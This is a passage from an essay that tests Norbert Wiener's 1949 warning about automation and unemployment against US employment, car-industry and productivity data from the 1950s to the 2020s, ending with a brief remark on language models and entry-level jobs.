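Wiener warned that a war might bring large-scale unemployment within two years. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, ten months after his letter, was the first test of that warning. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1946 to date*, unemployment averaged 5.3 per cent in 1950, 3.3 per cent in 1951, 3.0 per cent in 1952 and 2.9 per cent in 1953. The 1953 figure is the lowest in the series, which runs to 2016.

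This does not refute Wiener, because the Korean War did not create the urgent shortage of workers that he assumed in his warning. The civilian labour force shrank only from 62.2 million in 1950 to 62.0 million in 1951, then grew to 63.0 million by 1953. Factories met the extra demand by hiring. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Nonfarm Establishments—Employees, Hours, and Earnings by Industry* (2003) puts manufacturing employment at 15.2 million in 1950 and 17.5 million in 1953.

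Wiener seems to have had a much larger war in mind than the one in Korea. American troops were already fighting there when the Brooklyn Daily Eagle reported his warning on 18 August 1950, in the article that Afflictor reprints, but he described a war with Russia. The quotations closely follow his book, which he must have finished before the fighting started, so we can't tell from them what he thought of Korea. At the managers' dinner that TIME covered, he said mass unemployment was very likely if there was a third World War.

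The crisis Wiener expected once the soldiers came home did not follow the Korean War either. After the truce, factories cut 1.2 million jobs in an ordinary recession. Unemployment rose to 5.5 per cent in 1954 but fell back to 4.4 per cent a year later. The part of his forecast about war remains untested.

### The years 1959 to 1969

Wiener's main guess was that the critical situation would come between 1959 and 1969. The table compares the official figures for those years with those for 1949. The motor-vehicle column, which includes parts makers, comes from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time and part-time employees*.

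| Year | Unemployment rate (%) | Manufacturing jobs (millions) | Motor-vehicle jobs (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 5.9 | 14.4 | 735 |
| 1959 | 5.5 | 16.7 | 684 |
| 1960 | 5.5 | 16.8 | 717 |
| 1961 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 641 |
| 1962 | 5.5 | 16.9 | 699 |
| 1963 | 5.7 | 17.0 | 743 |
| 1964 | 5.2 | 17.3 | 766 |
| 1965 | 4.5 | 18.1 | 843 |
| 1966 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 876 |
| 1967 | 3.8 | 19.4 | 831 |
| 1968 | 3.6 | 19.8 | 887 |
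| 1969 | 3.5 | 20.2 | 919 |

Unemployment never came near the level of the 1930s, and by the end of the period factories had 5.7 million more employees than when Wiener wrote. Manufacturing's share of all non-farm jobs fell from 33.7 per cent in 1950 to 27.3 per cent in 1970, but only because other employers grew faster.

People still worried about unemployment in the early 1960s. After 1953, it had settled at a higher level in each successive boom, and many blamed machines. George Meany, the president of the AFL-CIO, told its convention that automation was "rapidly becoming a curse to our society". TIME reported this with some surprise, since 70 million Americans had jobs.

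Congress responded in 1964 by creating a commission, which The New York Review of Books described as "appointed to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its fourteen members included Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. Only two members were economists. Conversable Economist (2014) notes that unemployment was down to 3.8 per cent by the time the commission reported in February 1966.

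The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) blamed the high unemployment after 1953 on weak growth in demand. Its reasoning is a matter of arithmetic. Let *g* be the yearly growth of national output, *p* the growth of output per hour of work, *n* the growth of the labour force and *h* the rate at which working hours shorten. Unemployment falls only if

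$$g > p + n - h$$

The commission put *p* at 2.8 per cent, the coming growth of the labour force at 1.9 per cent and the effect of shorter hours at about 0.3 per cent. On these figures, output had to grow by more than 4.4 per cent a year for unemployment to fall. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year. The labour force was growing more slowly then, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of annual output growth would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960 output growth averaged slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year, helped from 1964 by tax cuts, and unemployment fell.

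This is good evidence against Wiener's forecast. If machines had made millions of people unemployable, extra spending would have pushed up prices without getting those people hired. The Vietnam War also helped lower unemployment, as the commission's chairman acknowledged, but it cannot explain most of the change, because civilian employment rose from 65.7 million in 1961 to 77.9 million in 1969.

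The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It acknowledged that particular workers and places suffered. Coal mining, for example, lost 46 per cent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. The commission wanted the government to act as employer of last resort for people who could not find work. Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency, but they agreed that the problems of the next decade were economically soluble and that the real obstacles were political. The report, which Reuther signed, rejected the most alarming part of the warning he had received from Wiener, who had died in 1964.

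### Output and jobs in the car industry

The car industry was Wiener's own example of a future without employees, and it is a good place to see what he left out. The number of people an industry employs equals its output divided by output per worker:

$$E = \frac{Q}{P}$$

Automation raises *P*. If *Q* stays the same, *E* has to fall, which is how Wiener reasoned. Cain's *Motor-vehicle factory sales, by vehicle type* gives American sales of 6.25 million cars, trucks and buses in 1949 and 10.15 million in 1969. Dividing these by the employment figures gives 8.5 vehicles per worker in 1949 and 11.0 in 1969, a rise of 30 per cent. At 1969 productivity, the industry would have needed about 566,000 people to make its 1949 output, 169,000 fewer than it employed in 1949. But output rose by 62 per cent, so employment rose by a factor of 1.62/1.30, or about 1.25, and the industry gained 184,000 jobs.

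Output grew partly because the population and incomes grew, but productivity also helped by making cars easier to afford. By Cain's figures, the average factory price of a car rose from about $1,300 in 1949 to $2,280 in 1969. Average factory pay rose faster, from $1.38 to $3.19 an hour. A factory worker therefore had to work about 940 hours to earn the factory price of a car in 1949, and about 715 in 1969. Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, made the same point in a 1955 speech quoted in TIME's *AUTOMATION*. He said that a 1955 car built with the tools of 1908 would cost more than $65,000, and asked how many jobs there would then be in Detroit.

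Vehicles per worker is a crude measure of productivity, because cars were more elaborate by 1969 and because the ratio varies with the state of trade. It rose from 8.5 in 1949 to 10.0 in 1950. Between two boom years, 1950 and 1965, productivity rose by 31 per cent, nearly the same gain as in the first comparison, but employment rose by only 5 per cent. Demand grew faster than productivity over these two decades, though by a smaller margin than the first comparison suggests.

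Between 1953 and 1961 vehicle sales fell by 9 per cent while output per worker rose by 29 per cent, and the car industry lost 268,000 of its 909,000 jobs. (War work may have held down the number of vehicles per worker in 1953, which would exaggerate the productivity gain.) Wiener's forecast must have looked quite accurate in Detroit in 1961. Over the next eight years, sales rose by 52 per cent and the industry more than regained the lost jobs. Commentary's *Automation and the State*, written during this period, called it "highly improbable" that mature industries such as cars and steel would sell enough to replace the jobs they had shed, which proved wrong at least for cars.

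The new jobs often went to other people in other places. Rise Up Detroit's *Jobs and Unemployment* reports that the workforce at Ford's River Rouge plant, the largest employer of black workers in the area, shrank from 85,000 in 1945 to 54,000 in 1954 and 30,000 in 1960. It attributes this to automation, but the only direct count it gives is 4,185 jobs eliminated between 1951 and 1953. Ford was also moving work to new plants, which reduced employment at the Rouge but not necessarily nationally.

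### The figure of 160,000 lost jobs

Accounts of Wiener's warning often add that 160,000 UAW members later lost their jobs to automation. Jonah Sinick's blog post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes this claim from a paper on Wiener's social concerns. The quoted passage describes a "first wave" of more than a million lost factory jobs, in a decline that began in the 1960s. It gives no source for the numbers and no years for the wave.

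The passage almost certainly places the loss of 160,000 UAW jobs in the wrong decade. Between 1960 and 1969, manufacturing gained 3.4 million jobs and the car industry gained about 200,000. The claim fits the years from 1953 to 1961 much better, when manufacturing lost 1.2 million jobs. A loss of 160,000 UAW jobs is quite plausible for that period, since the car industry alone lost more, but automation was not the only cause. Car makers also sold fewer vehicles in 1961 than in 1953, and they would have needed about 62,000 more workers to match their 1953 sales. The fall in employment was also temporary, but the passage presents it as the start of a permanent one.

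### When the machine arrived

The computer-controlled machine in Wiener's letter came later than the transfer lines of the 1950s, and its components appeared separately over several years. In 1961 General Motors installed the first industrial robot, the Unimate, in New Jersey to lift hot castings out of a die-casting machine. It followed stored instructions but could not sense where a casting lay. The small PDP-8 computer went on sale in 1965 for about $18,000, still several times the price Wiener had guessed. General Motors received the first programmable controllers, rugged computers that read sensors and switch machinery on and off, in 1969. Intel began selling a processor on a single chip in 1971.

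So the technology reached car plants at the end of Wiener's ten to twenty years, and most other factories got it later. Such a delay was normal. In a study for the 1966 commission, Frank Lynn examined twenty major innovations and found that those of the post-war period took an average of fourteen years to get from basic discovery to commercial use. Edwin Mansfield found a similar lag in another study, followed by one to fifteen years before half the firms in an industry had adopted the innovation. On these averages, an idea from 1949 would have come into use around 1963 and reached half the firms in an industry between 1964 and 1978. Lynn also found that innovations developed with federal money took 19 years and privately funded ones 31. Wiener was therefore right that government effort speeds up development, but his two-year estimate, modelled on wartime radar, would have been exceptional.

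Wiener expected the technology somewhat too early, but he was much more wrong about its economic effects. Even after the 1960s, once the machines had spread, mass unemployment did not follow. Manufacturing employment fell from a peak of 21.0 million in 1979 to 16.7 million in 2002, while total non-farm employment rose from 89.8 million to 130.8 million. Unemployment averaged 9.7 per cent in 1982 and 9.6 per cent in 2010, each time after a severe recession, and then fell again. In 2000, three decades after the first programmable controllers, it was 4.0 per cent, and 64.4 per cent of the adult population had work, the highest share in the series.

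### The dispute over the verdict

Sinick reaches a similar conclusion and blames Wiener's method. He thinks Wiener trusted one argument that looked strong and paid too little attention to economics and the history of earlier machines. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so thirty units make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, the same thirty units can make fifteen of each, and everyone still has work. This depends on people wanting, and being able to buy, 50% more hot dogs. Car makers found enough buyers for their increased output in the 1960s but not in the late 1950s.

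In *Were the Luddites right?*, a magazine column that misdates the letter to 1948, Bailey observes that the mass unemployment Wiener forecast did not occur, and that the number of Americans in work grew from 59 million in 1950 to 146 million in 2007. The numbers are correct, but a growing population would have raised the total anyway. The share of adults in work is better evidence, and it also rose, from 56.1 to 63.0 per cent.

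One commenter on Sinick's post objects that events have not falsified the prediction, because machines had so far devalued people's physical work but not their mental work. Sinick answers that machines have taken over some mental work, such as finding a route or adding up a supermarket bill. The objection holds for Wiener's general argument in *Cybernetics*, but only weakly for the letter, in which he gave a date for a crisis caused by a much less capable machine. Another commenter could not find a timescale in Wiener's writings. The letter contains one, and so does his 1950 book, as Love, Adamson and colleagues point out in *The Future of Work in the Age of Automation*.

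Other objections concern the unemployment rate, which leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. A commenter prefers the participation rate of men, which he says fell from 87.5 per cent in 1950 to about 70 per cent in the early 2010s. This decline is real, and the overall unemployment rate does not show it. Sinick replies that more young men now study, more men live into retirement, and more wives have jobs, which lessens the pressure on husbands to work. The timing also counts against automation as the main cause. Men's participation had already fallen to 77.0 per cent by 1981, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population 16 years and over*, so more than half of the fall came before computers and robots were common in factories. Participation by men and women together rose from 58.9 per cent in 1949 to 67.1 per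 cent in the late 1990s, before slipping to 62.8 per cent in 2016.

Wages better support Wiener's argument about mechanical slaves. Bailey cites an estimate that the real hourly wages of American men without a high-school diploma fell by nearly 30 per cent between 1973 and 2011. Cheap imports and weaker unions probably explain part of the fall. Still, someone who loses a union factory job and finds work in a supermarket is not counted as unemployed, but is worse off in roughly the way Wiener feared.

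### Robots, AI and judgment

Dizikes (2020), in *This was the year automation started taking over the workforce*, reports a finding that each industrial robot added in the United States between 1993 and 2007 eliminated about 3.3 jobs. The World Economic Forum's *This is why the US isn't ready for automation* (2017) gives an earlier estimate of 670,000 jobs lost in total. That loss is serious for the towns affected but small compared with the growth in employment between 1993 and 2007, which was 25.8 million. Dizikes also reports that new work of a similar kind made up for the jobs automation destroyed until about 1987, but no longer fully did so afterwards. If this is right, the adjustment that protected employment in the 1960s has weakened, although people have continued to find jobs of other kinds.

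PBS reports a study from Ball State University that attributes 13 per cent of lost American factory jobs to trade and 88 per cent to robots and other domestic causes. The 88 per cent covers everything that lets a factory make more with fewer people, not only robots. PBS adds that General Motors makes more vehicles than in the 1970s with barely a third of the 600,000 workers it had then. The industry as a whole has changed much less, partly because other companies now make many of the cars and parts. American plants built 12.1 million vehicles in 2015, against 7.9 million in 1960, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Annual U.S. Motor Vehicle Production and Factory (Wholesale) Sales* (2017). In 2024 the industry still had the equivalent of 977,000 full-time employees, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time equivalent employees*. That count uses a newer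 definition of the industry than the figures for the 1950s and 1960s. Seventy-five years after the letter, automobile assembly lines without employees do not exist on any large scale.

The old argument about productivity and demand came up again at General Motors in 2026. Unions said that 50 AI-equipped robots had replaced 1,000 workers at Factory Zero, the company's electric-vehicle plant. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, disagreed in *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 GM Workers*, blaming disappointing sales of electric vehicles after the federal tax credit for buyers ended. The unions' figure implies twenty jobs lost per robot, six times the estimate for 1993 to 2007. The comparison is loose because the older estimate covers the whole economy and much simpler robots, but it makes weak sales the more likely main cause.

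Wiener's claim that machines would replace judgment describes today's AI better than anything General Motors installed in the 1960s. A language model can draft, classify, calculate and write programs, the kind of routine mental work he thought machines would devalue. The effect on total employment is hard to see so far. The unemployment rate averaged 3.6 per cent in 2023 and 4.0 per cent in 2024, and Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener*, writes that it has not risen dramatically in recent years. But he also cites analysis that AI adoption has affected the number of entry-level jobs. That effect could grow for some time before it changed the national rate, because a firm can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone, as the New York newspapers did when their printers retired.
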